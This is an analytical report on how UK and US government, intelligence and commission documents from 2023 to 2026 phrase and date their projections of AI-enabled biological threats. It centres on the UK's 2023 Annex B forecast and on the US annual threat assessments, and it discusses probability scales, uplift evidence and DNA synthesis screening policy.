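# Government and commission projections of AI-enabled biological threats, 2023 to 2026

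## How official bodies state what AI may do to biological threats

Since 2023, governments, intelligence agencies and commissions have published judgments on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make biological attacks easier, and when. A biological attack is the deliberate use of a virus, a bacterium or a toxin from a living thing to cause harm. The documents contain projections, which are statements about what will, may or will not happen. Some projections have a horizon, the period they cover ("to 2025", "during the next year"), and a few have a probability. Many have neither, which is largely why they are hard to interpret and even harder to check.

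### Two kinds of AI system

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from text, and they answer questions and carry out tasks that a user gives them in words. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. Official documents use several labels for these tools. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, uses the wider term "biological AI models".

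The standard account of why the difference matters comes from Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). On this account, language models mostly lower barriers by putting existing knowledge and capabilities within reach of more people, while design tools mostly raise the ceiling on what already skilled people could make. Worries about a lone attacker are therefore mainly about language models, and worries about a state programme are mainly about design tools. Sandbrink described these risks as still largely speculative, and expected the two kinds of tool to become more dangerous in combination, with a chatbot helping an unskilled user to run an expert's tool.

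The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international expert panel, reports that general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools through ordinary language, though how much this helps novices is unclear. Language models and biological design tools still differ in who controls them. A small number of companies build the leading language models and can put filters on them. Design tools are more widely spread. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey of 375 such tools, in which only 3% had any safeguards. A claim about what "AI" will do to biological threats can therefore be true of only one of the two kinds.

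### From intent to harm

A biological attack has several stages, and failure at any of them stops it. The attacker must know what to do, obtain materials (including the agent or the means to make it), succeed at the laboratory work, and deliver the result to victims.

Much of the dispute over AI is about the laboratory stage, particularly tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written protocols but still failed in the laboratory. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into types that AI might affect unequally. Chatbots may remain largely unable to provide muscle memory, such as the handling of instruments, unless robots take over the handling. They could much more easily supply the small undocumented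 adjustments that an expert could explain if asked, and the knowledge that is normally spread across a team of people from different fields.

The main checkpoint at the materials stage is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer's identity to keep dangerous sequences from reaching the wrong people. Nearly every proposal in the field includes stronger screening, because a design can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Sandbrink also expected design tools to make screening less effective where it relies on similarity to known threats.

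An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which stage an AI system helps with. Suppose a group has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the knowledge right and a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at each of the other three stages. Its overall chance is 1 in 2,000. An AI system that removed the knowledge barrier completely would raise that to 1 in 1,000. One that instead raised the chance of success in laboratory work from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 would raise the overall chance to 1 in 400. Real stages are not independent, and nobody has good figures for any of them. But removing a barrier still helps an attacker only to the extent that the barrier was stopping them. Two experts can therefore agree about what information a chatbot can provide, yet differ by a large factor in their estimates of the danger, because they disagree about why past attempts failed.

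### Four claims that run together

Official texts often slide between four different claims:

- a model knows more, in the sense that it answers more of the relevant questions correctly;
- a person with the model can do more;
- an attack is more likely;
- an attack would be worse.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. For example, one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That is only weak evidence of uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with what the same person could do without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, usually people who have only the internet. In a 2023 exercise, students with no scientific training used chatbots for an hour and came away with worrying planning information. Sandbrink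 pointed out that no control group tried to find the same information by ordinary searching, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added.

Better studies are hard to run because researchers who tested the real task might break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. They instead use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and hope that the results carry over to the real task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, while a more recent study found that systems without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks.

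The likelihood of a biological attack depends on what AI lets people do, but also on things no model test measures: how many people want to carry out an attack, how many try, and how many the police catch first. Likelihood can rise even if AI provides no uplift. Sandbrink argued that if AI systems make the work look more achievable, more groups may try, and one of them may succeed. Severity is a separate question. According to the summary in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), a committee of the US National Academies judged in March 2025 that available tools could design toxins, but that the resulting threat would probably stay local and not reach the scale of an epidemic. The term "increased risk" covers both new ways to cause local harm and new ways to cause a pandemic, which call for very different responses.

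A 2024 report by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons combined several claims in one sentence. It projected that AI tools may change the threat landscape, including by "influencing the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack", as quoted in Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Because "or" joins the three, the sentence would be true if any one of them changed, in either direction and by any amount.

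### Words and numbers

Intelligence agencies have long known that readers take the same word to mean different odds, and both the UK and the US have fixed scales that tie certain words to ranges of probability. The UK government printed its scale, called the probability yardstick, in its 2023 forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The US scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

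| UK term | UK range | Nearest US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
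| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The UK and US scales look similar, but their terms do not always match. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "unlikely" on the US scale. The UK scale also has gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for an 8% chance, while the US scale has no such gaps.

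Both systems separate probability from confidence, which is a judgment about how solid the basis for an assessment is. An analyst can think something likely on limited evidence. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out separate confidence ratings of high, moderate and low, which depend on the information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the subject is changing. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

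"Could", "may" and "might" are on neither scale. The omission is deliberate at least in the UK, whose government cites "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as wording that implies a judgment without making clear what it is. For a Cold War survey reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to common expressions, and counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met that threshold, and "may" narrowly met it with 73%. "Might" did not, and neither did "could", for which the most common answer was 50% but only 60% of analysts came within ten points of it. Reading "could" as a 50% chance would therefore be a mistake. In the 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran, which the periodical Foreknowledge (2012) reproduces,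 "might" and "may" mark cases where analysts could not assess the likelihood.

One document can use both kinds of wording. In its yearly threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that countries "probably will continue" to develop weapons of mass destruction, which means a likelihood of 55 to 80% on the directive's scale. It also wrote that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats", a statement with no probability or date attached.

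A term from the probability yardstick can make a forecast seem more precise than it is. In its 2023 forecast, the UK government wrote that generative AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower barriers for less sophisticated attackers of all kinds. The term means a probability of at least 95 percent, but the statement doesn't specify how far the barriers will fall. It is also unclear how strictly analysts follow the scales. A writer in The Cipher Brief with experience of intelligence work called the US scale restrictive and cumbersome, and thought analysts were "quite unlikely" to use it. The writer defined that phrase as under 30 percent, a cut-off found on neither the UK nor the US scale.

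### Who writes these documents

Intelligence assessments draw on the best access to secret information and follow the strictest rules on wording. ODNI requires analysts to stay independent of political considerations and tells them not to avoid difficult judgments merely to lower the risk of being wrong. In the UK, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) oversees standards for more than 1,700 analysts, and PHIA asks them to explain any probability wording that is not on the yardstick. The public sees only the unclassified part of these assessments. The US assessment is required by law and looks mainly at the next year, and its foreword ends with an offer of more information in a classified setting. Politics still affects which topics get space. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a congressional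 committee that the 2026 edition followed the priorities in the president's security strategy.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the DHS report, and the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote it. Such an office can draw on classified material, but its work also gives it programmes to run and a reason to find the subject important. The report used "may" and "could" to describe AI's effects. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, was firmer in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, saying that "AI is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors". It is unclear whether the report's wording or hers was the department's projection.

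Commissions write reports to prompt action. When Congress creates one, as it did with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, it asks for recommendations that it can turn into law, and the description of the threat supports them. A privately funded commission, such as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, has no legal mandate and must rely on its arguments and its members' standing to win attention. Neither kind has to use a probability scale. A commission also has much more to lose by failing to warn before an attack than by overstating the threat, though none of this makes its projections wrong.

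The same executive order called for the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), and the Department of Defense paid for it, but the academies are private nonprofit institutions working under a congressional charter of 1863. The National Academies say the committee's task was to write an unclassified report that all its members could agree on. Scientists writing by consensus from published evidence are much more comfortable stating what a tool can do today than guessing what a terrorist will do in three years. The international panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* also works from open evidence, and it has to find wording that experts from many countries can accept, so it often records a disagreement instead of settling it. The panel notes that relevant data is often classified, so its "substantial uncertainty" is partly about what governments know.

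### Three questions for every projection

Recording what an official body projected, and for when, requires naming the kind of AI system, identifying which of the four claims appears in the text, and quoting the verb exactly, so that "could" is not reported as "will".

A benchmark score, an uplift study, an intelligence source and a committee's reasoning support different claims, so it matters which of them an official statement rests on. A document that cites nothing may rest on secret evidence or on very little, and outside readers often can't tell which.

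Some official statements can be tested more easily than others. In March 2025 the academy committee found that no available tool could design a new virus, and a laboratory result could contradict that finding. A statement that AI could increase the likelihood of an attack is harder to test, because it is consistent with an attack next year and with fifty years without one.

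## The UK government's 2023 forecast of generative AI risks to 2025

The UK government's October 2023 forecast has an end date and a printed probability scale, which should make it easier to test than most official statements about AI and biology. However, it gives probabilities for only some of its judgments on biology, and not for the most direct one.

The forecast is Annex B of a discussion paper that the government wrote for the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The six-page forecast covers all kinds of security risks from generative AI (systems that create new content such as text and images). Most of it concerns fraud, hacking and disinformation, and a few sentences in three places discuss biology.

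The UK government made these judgments in 2023, but some summaries date the forecast to 2025, when most of the period it covers had passed, because the web page is marked "Updated 28 April 2025". The landing page of the government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), gives the publication date as 25 October 2023 and lists one later change, the addition of a report on scenarios for 2030 as Annex C. The PDF of the forecast, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, has the same wording on biology as the updated page.

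### Sources and scope

The UK government described its sources in one sentence, as existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open sources. Annex B has no footnotes and cites no study. Its only data are in three charts, which show how quickly ChatGPT and other apps reached 100 million users, whether universities or companies built the notable AI systems of the past two decades, and how much computing power went into training such systems. None of the charts concerns biological weapons. The government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* mentions only the intelligence assessments among these sources. It is therefore unclear whether the sentences on biology rest on secret reporting or on published papers. The government gave no confidence rating for any of its judgments.

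The government also left out risks from military uses of generative AI. It didn't say whether a state's secret weapons programme counts as a military use, but presumably it does, since the actors in Annex B are criminals, terrorists, activists and lone individuals. The forecast doesn't cover biological design tools either, which might help to design viruses. A model that generates new protein sequences would fit the annex's definition of generative AI, but the statements on weapons seem to cover only chatbots.

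### The wording on biology

The government made its most direct statement under "Weapon instruction", in a list of the most significant risks that could emerge by 2025. It wrote that generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" for attacks by violent non-state actors, including chemical, biological and radiological attacks. It gave no probability, and "can" describes something already possible in October 2023. The claim is only about information and would also have been true of a search engine, but the government did not compare generative AI with one.

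In the same passage, the government wrote that leading AI firms were building safeguards of varying effectiveness, and that other barriers, such as acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, "will persist". It added that these barriers "have been falling and generative AI could accelerate this trend". Both statements can be true, since barriers can weaken and still keep people out. But they don't indicate how strong the barriers would be in 2025, which a policymaker would want to know.

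The government judged that generative AI had "the potential to enhance" terrorist capabilities in six areas, including weapons development, but that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" (at least 95%) to using it for sophisticated physical attacks. The second judgment is the forecast's most confident one bearing on biology, but it is a very modest claim, because a supply chain that delayed an attacker by a week would still be an impediment. The government also didn't define "sophisticated", so the judgment may not cover a crude attack with a simple toxin.

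In its conclusions, the government saw a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50%) that generative AI would, by 2025, speed up some of the technologies it converges with, and it named quantum computing, novel materials, telecommunications and biotechnologies. Faster progress in telecommunications alone would make this forecast true. If "some" means at least one, the implied chance for biotechnology by itself can't be above 50%. The forecast also concerns progress in general, most of which would be welcome.

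The government came closest to dating the danger in the next sentence, where it wrote that increases in risk from these convergences "will likely be felt beyond 2025" (55 to 75%). The other 25 to 45% is hard to interpret because the added risk might arrive earlier or never arrive, and those possibilities would call for opposite policies.

### Less skilled attackers and open models

Two supporting judgments matter for biology, although neither is about it. One is that generative AI will almost certainly lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. In the summary at the front of Annex B, the government wrote that the spread of these tools will almost certainly "enable less-sophisticated threat actors to conduct previously unattainable attacks". That is a much stronger claim than the one in the body, at the same 95% probability, because lower barriers don't guarantee that anyone will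 succeed in such an attack.

Both versions cover attacks of every kind, including fraud by someone who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails in a language he barely speaks. The government ranked digital risks as the most likely and the most harmful to 2025, which suggests it mainly had such cases in mind. Quoting the 95% as a forecast about biological weapons misreads it. It would also be a misreading to apply the government's judgment that physical security risks "will likely rise" to pathogens, because that judgment is about AI inside infrastructure and buildings.

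The other supporting judgment concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. The government thought these would almost certainly improve but were "highly unlikely" (10 to 20%) to be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025. It warned that open models without effective safeguards could allow malicious use. This matters for biology because the filters on commercial models are the only barrier in Annex B that AI companies control, and people who run a model on their own machines can often remove its filters. The government did not estimate how far behind open models would be, and one that trailed the commercial leader at the end of 2025 could still be more capable than any model that existed when the forecast was written.

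### When the forecast period ended

Annex B uses more than one time horizon. Its summary contains the judgment that "by 2025" generative AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. The body repeats this almost word for word but replaces "by 2025" with "over the next 18 months", which, counted from publication, ended on 25 April 2025. The forecast covered a little over 14 months if "to 2025" means up to the start of that year, or a little over 26 if it includes all of 2025. One item in the list of risks that could emerge by 2025, on synthetic media, extends to 2026.

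These differences are large in a field that moves this fast. OpenAI released o3, the model that outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, on 16 April 2025. By then the forecast period had ended on the shortest reading, had nine days left on the 18-month reading, and had more than eight months left on the longest. A longer period also makes the reassuring judgments harder to satisfy, because barriers have more time to fail, and makes statements that biotechnology will speed up easier to satisfy.

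### What would count against each statement

Readers who want to test these statements have to supply definitions that the government left out. The versions below use the end of 2025 as the deadline because that is the latest date the forecast could mean.

| Statement in Annex B | Stated probability | A version that evidence could settle | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI can assemble knowledge for biological attacks | None | A widely available model gives mostly correct answers to questions that matter for such an attack | Expert tests in which leading models, without their filters, mostly fail or mislead |
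| Supply chains remain an impediment to sophisticated attacks | 95–100% | A non-state group with a capable chatbot still has serious trouble getting specialised materials | A real case in which such a group got them with little delay or risk |
| Other barriers, such as tacit knowledge, persist | None | Most novices with a chatbot still fail at a complete laboratory project | A controlled study in which most of them succeed |
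| Generative AI could speed the fall of these barriers | None | Novices with a chatbot do better in the laboratory than novices with only the internet | Several large trials that find no difference |
| Generative AI speeds up some converging technologies, biotechnology among them | 40–50% | Projects in at least one of the four named fields finish measurably sooner because of generative AI | No measurable gain in any of the four |
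| Added risk from convergence comes after 2025 | 55–75% | Evidence of greater danger from AI-assisted biotechnology first appears in 2026 or later | A serious AI-assisted attempt before 2026, or many years with no added danger |
| Barriers fall for less skilled attackers of all kinds | 95–100% | People without expertise use AI to carry out attacks that were beyond them before | Investigations that find AI use only among already skilled attackers |
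| Open models overtake the commercial leaders | 10–20% | A downloadable model ranks first across a broad set of tests | For the government's doubt to look wrong, one such model is enough |

Strictly, no evidence could refute the statement that AI "could" make barriers fall faster. Trials that found no difference would only make it less interesting. Years without an attack wouldn't confirm the supply-chain judgment, because it's possible that nobody tried, or that the police stopped an attempt and kept it secret.

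The government also took more risk with some of its probabilities than with others. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Using the middle of each probability range, the "realistic possibility" of faster technology scores 0.30 if it came true and 0.20 if it didn't. Both are close to 0.25, so the government risked little with that forecast. "Almost certainly" scores close to 0 if right and 0.95 if wrong, which is a real risk, but the government used it for claims so vague that they could hardly turn out false. The two claims most useful to a biosecurity official, about weapon instruction and falling barriers, can't be scored because the government gave no probability for them.

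### The main paper's passage on biology

The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, has a longer passage on "dual-use science", research that can serve both good and harmful ends. The paper carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent government policy. Eight outside specialists in AI, computing or security commented on a draft, but none specialised in biology.

The passage is more cautious than Annex B. The government said that leading models could already give laboratory instructions tailored to the user, had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, and could direct cloud laboratories, automated facilities that customers operate remotely. But it judged the effect of current systems on biological and chemical risks "still limited", and thought that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. Advances in AI and laboratory automation "could" lower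 some of these barriers in the near future. The government acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, and that nobody yet knew whether the models added anything to an ordinary web search, because studies hadn't controlled for that. Annex B omits this last qualification, which is the most important one in the set of documents.

Annex B and the main paper also differ on supply chains. Annex B treats them as an obstacle to attackers. In the main paper, the government wrote that current AI systems pose risks particularly where biological and chemical supply chains "already feature vulnerabilities", and that models may tell users how to acquire materials. For the second claim, it cited the 2023 student exercise, which had no control group. The two views can both be true if supply chains are strong in most places and weak in a few. But an attacker needs only one weak supplier,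 and a chatbot that helps to find it would weaken the obstacle Annex B relies on.

The main paper also covers biological design tools, although the government formally limited its scope to general-purpose systems. It describes tools that could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions, and notes that safeguards are difficult because developers often release such tools openly. It adds that general-purpose models could make the tools easier to use. The passage gives no timeline for these developments. It uses only one term from the probability scale, "likely", and applies it to future models having more knowledge and better reasoning, not to anything an attacker might do.

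Unlike Annex B, the passage has footnotes, but six of the sixteen cite the same then-unpublished report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. That report is the only source for the statements that experts disagree, that attackers could exploit laboratory instructions and that significant barriers remain.

A more troubling footnote appears just before the passage on biology. The government wrote there that frontier AI may help people to "design biological or chemical weapons", among other harms. In the next sentence, it wrote that frontier AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower barriers for less sophisticated attackers, with a footnote to Annex B, which cites no sources. The annex's judgment is about attacks of every kind, but in the main paper it follows a mention of biological weapons. A reader could easily conclude that the government put the chance of easier biological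 attacks at 95% or more and cited evidence for it.

### The Biological Security Strategy, before and after

Four months before Annex B, the government published the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), which covers biological risks of all kinds but barely mentions AI misuse. The government presented AI mostly as a benefit, with a case study on AlphaFold, a system from the London company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It also warned that more people now had the skills for high-risk research at low cost, and that attackers could misuse DNA synthesis to build new pathogens. The only risk it tied to AI by name was "cyberbiosecurity", which arises when biology comes to depend on automated, connected equipment.

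The strategy does repeat one specific forecast from the March 2021 Integrated Review of foreign and security policy, in which the government judged it likely that a terrorist group would launch a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. On the scale in Annex B, "likely" would mean 55 to 75%. A chemical attack anywhere in the world would presumably count, so the figure for biology alone must be lower, perhaps by a lot. The government already considered such an attack more likely than not before ChatGPT was released, so an attack by 2030 would not by itself show that AI had made a difference.

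The government also promised in 2023 to forecast each year how long-term global trends would affect biological security, and to publish a redacted version where possible. These forecasts would have been a natural place to update Annex B, but neither of the two progress reports since then lists a published forecast. The first, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), lists a new "all source" threat assessment on chemical, biological and radiological security, for use inside government.

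In that July 2025 report, the government wrote that AI-enabled scientific tools and engineering biology "have the potential to introduce new risks of misuse". This is weaker than anything in the main 2023 paper, even though models had improved a great deal since. The government's actions are more informative than its wording. It had set up a standing team, at what is now the AI Security Institute, to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, and had worked with companies on the companies' own danger thresholds. It is less clear whether the state has its own thresholds. When an MP asked about this in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, described defining them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a shared responsibility, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

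By July 2026, the UK government was describing the threat in the present tense, without "could" or "may". Its second progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), said that the threats to the UK had become "more significant and complex" over the year. It described AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory robots as "giving greater access to the necessary skills and knowledge" for high-risk research, and as providing new opportunities for hostile actors to pursue biological weapons. If this is right, the barriers that Annex B expected to persist have weakened at least somewhat. But the passage gives no probability, no date and no evidence that a reader could check, and it treats several technologies together, so readers can't tell how much of the change is due to AI.

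The report's only example of a deliberate threat is the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine. The UK and four other European countries attribute the poisoning to Russia, and the government doesn't suggest that AI was involved. Elsewhere in the report, the government promised to review how easily people can get plants they could use to make lethal toxins. That concern is about crude attacks, which the reassurance about "sophisticated" ones in Annex B may never have covered.

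### The plans for gene synthesis rules

Companies that make DNA to order are an obvious place to tighten controls if the government still believes that access to physical materials is what holds attackers back. It has moved slowly in that direction. In 2023 it wrote that it might encourage companies to screen DNA orders and customers, and might set requirements for selling or operating benchtop synthesis machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. It issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and in July 2025 noted that it could make the guidance law if necessary. A year later it had surveyed how many companies and users were following the guidance, but didn't give the result. It promised to decide within twelve months whether to make the guidance law, and to look at options for legislation against misuse of "AI-enabled biological capabilities".

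In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was planning to regulate, in a story that the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The details, which came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, were less definite than the headline. Ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to make laboratories verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI firms and universities that hold large collections of genome data. A government spokesperson confirmed none of this, but said "we are not standing still" and noted that the UK had been the second country to publish screening guidance.

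The story presents the plan as regulation of AI in gene synthesis, but a screening law of this kind would apply whether or not the customer had used AI, so it would be useful even if the projections about AI turned out to be wrong. Its main limit is that customers can order from abroad. As The Star noted, UK rules can achieve only so much unless other centres of gene synthesis adopt similar ones. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the UK's efforts with those of the United States, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects the American market to matter more than diplomacy. If companies had to screen to sell in the United States, many might screen everywhere.

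### MI5 and the AI Biosecurity Lab

The security service, MI5, has spoken publicly more about intentions than capabilities. In October 2025 its director general, Ken McCallum, said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, KION reported. He also warned against "hype and scaremongering". Annex B had listed weapons development among the areas where AI might help terrorists. McCallum's remark is evidence that some had tried to use AI for weapons research, but not that it had helped them, and he didn't say which weapons they were researching. A year later he warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

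On 24 October 2026, almost exactly three years after Annex B was published, the government announced a new research organisation. In the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), officials wrote that increasingly capable AI systems "create new biological risks and could lower barriers to harmful activity". They stated as fact that AI creates new risks, whereas in 2023 the government had expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones. They were less definite about barriers. "Could lower" is weaker than the "almost certainly" of 2023, and weaker than what the government had written about access to skills and knowledge three months earlier. Officials may have become less sure, but more probably different teams wrote the texts without comparing the wording.

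The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, largely as credits for using their models. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

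## The US intelligence community's annual threat assessments, 2023 to 2026

US intelligence agencies publish a new threat assessment every year, whereas the UK government published a single forecast with an end date. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 US assessments contain nearly the same sentence about new biological threats, and it doesn't mention AI. Other passages link AI to chemical weapons in 2024 and to weapons in general in 2026.

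Each edition is the public version of a joint assessment by all the agencies. ODNI released the first of the four on 8 March 2023 (ODNI, 2023), but that edition used information only up to 18 January, seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The cutoffs for the later editions were 22 January 2024, 18 March 2025 and 14 March 2026.

### The recurring sentence

| Edition | What advances in biology could do | Closest link between AI and weapons |
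|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "could enable development of novel biological weapons that complicate detection, attribution, and treatment" | AI and biotechnology are spreading too fast for governments and companies to "prevent dangerous outcomes" |
| 2024 | "could enable development of novel biological threats" | "new chemical weapons" as an unintended consequence of AI |
| 2025 | No such sentence | China's pursuit of AI for "intelligent weapons" |
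| 2026 | "could lead to novel biological threats", or make accidental releases more likely | AI may "aid in weapons and systems design" |

In the 2023 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community attributed the danger to "rapid advances in dual-use technology". It named four fields: bioinformatics (using computers to analyze biological data), synthetic biology (designing and building biological parts and organisms), nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and genomic editing (making chosen changes to DNA). The agencies named the same four fields in 2024 and 2026.

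In its 2024 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community changed "weapons" to "threats" and dropped the words about detection, attribution and treatment. "Threat" is a broader term than "weapon", since it could include a dangerous microbe that nobody has tried to use. The dropped words were the only explanation of why a new weapon would be worse than an old one. The agencies gave no reason for the edit and may only have wanted to shorten the text.

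The 2026 version is looser still. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that the advances could lead to new threats or raise the chance of "biological safety events", its term for accidents in which pathogens escape. Because of the "or", a rise in laboratory accidents alone would make the sentence true, even if attackers gained nothing. The agencies also replaced "dual-use technology" with "dual-use biotechnology". The sentence therefore fits AI less well than it did in 2023, because AI in general is clearly a dual-use technology but a chatbot is hardly biotechnology.

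The sentence doesn't mention AI, and anyone who quotes the 2024 version as the US intelligence view of AI and biological weapons is reading AI into it. The mistake is easy to make, particularly in the 2024 edition, where a passage on AI appears two pages earlier. Biological design tools arguably belong to bioinformatics, so the sentence may cover them without naming them, but it doesn't cover a language model that coaches a novice. The agencies had also settled on the list by January 2023. If they had wanted it to reflect advances in AI, they would probably have added AI by 2026, when they gave the subject its own section in the same document.

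The 2025 edition omits the sentence, most likely because of its layout. That year the U.S. Intelligence Community arranged its material by actor, starting with criminals and terrorists and moving on to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It had no chapter on technology or on weapons of mass destruction in general, so a sentence about what science might make possible, not tied to a particular country or group, didn't fit anywhere. In 2026 the agencies restored both the sentence and chapters on types of threat.

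Nothing else in the 2025 edition links AI to biological threats. The agencies judged that China's military "probably plans" to use language models for deception, fake news, imitating people and enabling attack networks. A section headed "Biosecurity" covers the origins of COVID-19 and American dependence on Chinese medicines. The edition mentions AI and biotechnology together only as industries that China wants to lead.

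### Where the agencies tied AI to weapons

The agencies came closest to linking AI with biology in a general remark about technology, made in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 they wrote that new technologies, "particularly in the fields of AI and biotechnology", were spreading faster than companies and governments could respond. They judged it likely that emerging technologies would combine to produce breakthroughs, which "could lead to the rapid development of asymmetric threats" (threats that let a weaker opponent hurt a stronger one). "Likely" means 55 to 80% on the agencies' scale, but it applies only to the breakthroughs, not to the threats.

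In the 2024 version, the agencies kept this remark but gave advanced drones as an example of an asymmetric threat. They also replaced the words about preventing dangerous outcomes with words about civil liberties, privacy and ethics. These changes make it harder to read the remark as a prediction that AI and biotechnology will together produce something dangerous.

The 2024 edition contains one direct link between AI and a weapon of mass destruction. In a sentence about the economic effects of AI, the agencies listed possible "unintended consequences", which ranged from deepfakes and misinformation to "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons". They didn't say who might develop the chemical weapons, how likely this was or what the warning was based on. They didn't mention AI in the section on chemical weapons, where they expected that the use of such weapons could increase in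 the near future because more governments might turn them on dissidents, protesters or refugees.

The agencies may have been thinking of drug discovery. A few lines later, they explained that machine-learning models can predict how a potential drug will behave in the body, which saves laboratory work on compounds that would fail. A model that can predict harm could also help someone looking for harmful compounds. If that was their reasoning, it would apply to biological toxins too. But the agencies mentioned only chemistry, so quoting them on biology would again add something they left out.

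By 2026 the agencies had replaced the reference to chemical weapons with a statement that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design". The statement appears in a passage on the defence industry, between a remark about choosing targets in recent wars and one about cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles. The wording is broad enough to include pathogens, but a reader who didn't already have biology in mind would think of missiles and aircraft. "Has the potential" is not on the agencies' scale of likelihood, so even this general claim has no stated probability.

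### State programmes and lone attackers

The agencies wrote much more about biological weapons when they discussed governments. In 2024 they judged that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea could probably still make pathogens and toxins and use them as weapons. In 2026 they made a similar judgment about China, North Korea and Russia, but specified "traditional" pathogens and toxins. They added that North Korea was still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases, and that China and Russia had done so in the past.

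Iran no longer appeared on that list, though the agencies had not cleared it. In 2025 they judged that Iran "very likely" (80 to 95%) aimed to continue research on chemical and biological agents for offensive purposes. In 2026 they wrote that, before the US military campaign that began early that year, Iran had not abandoned its intention to work on biological agents, and that they were monitoring what it did next.

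The language about Russia became stronger. The agencies wrote in 2024 that Russia would "continue to pose" a chemical and biological threat, and in 2025 that this threat "is expanding". However, they usually treat chemical and biological warfare as one category, and the public examples for Russia are all chemical: nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018, and chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. It is therefore unclear from the public assessments how much of the expansion was biological.

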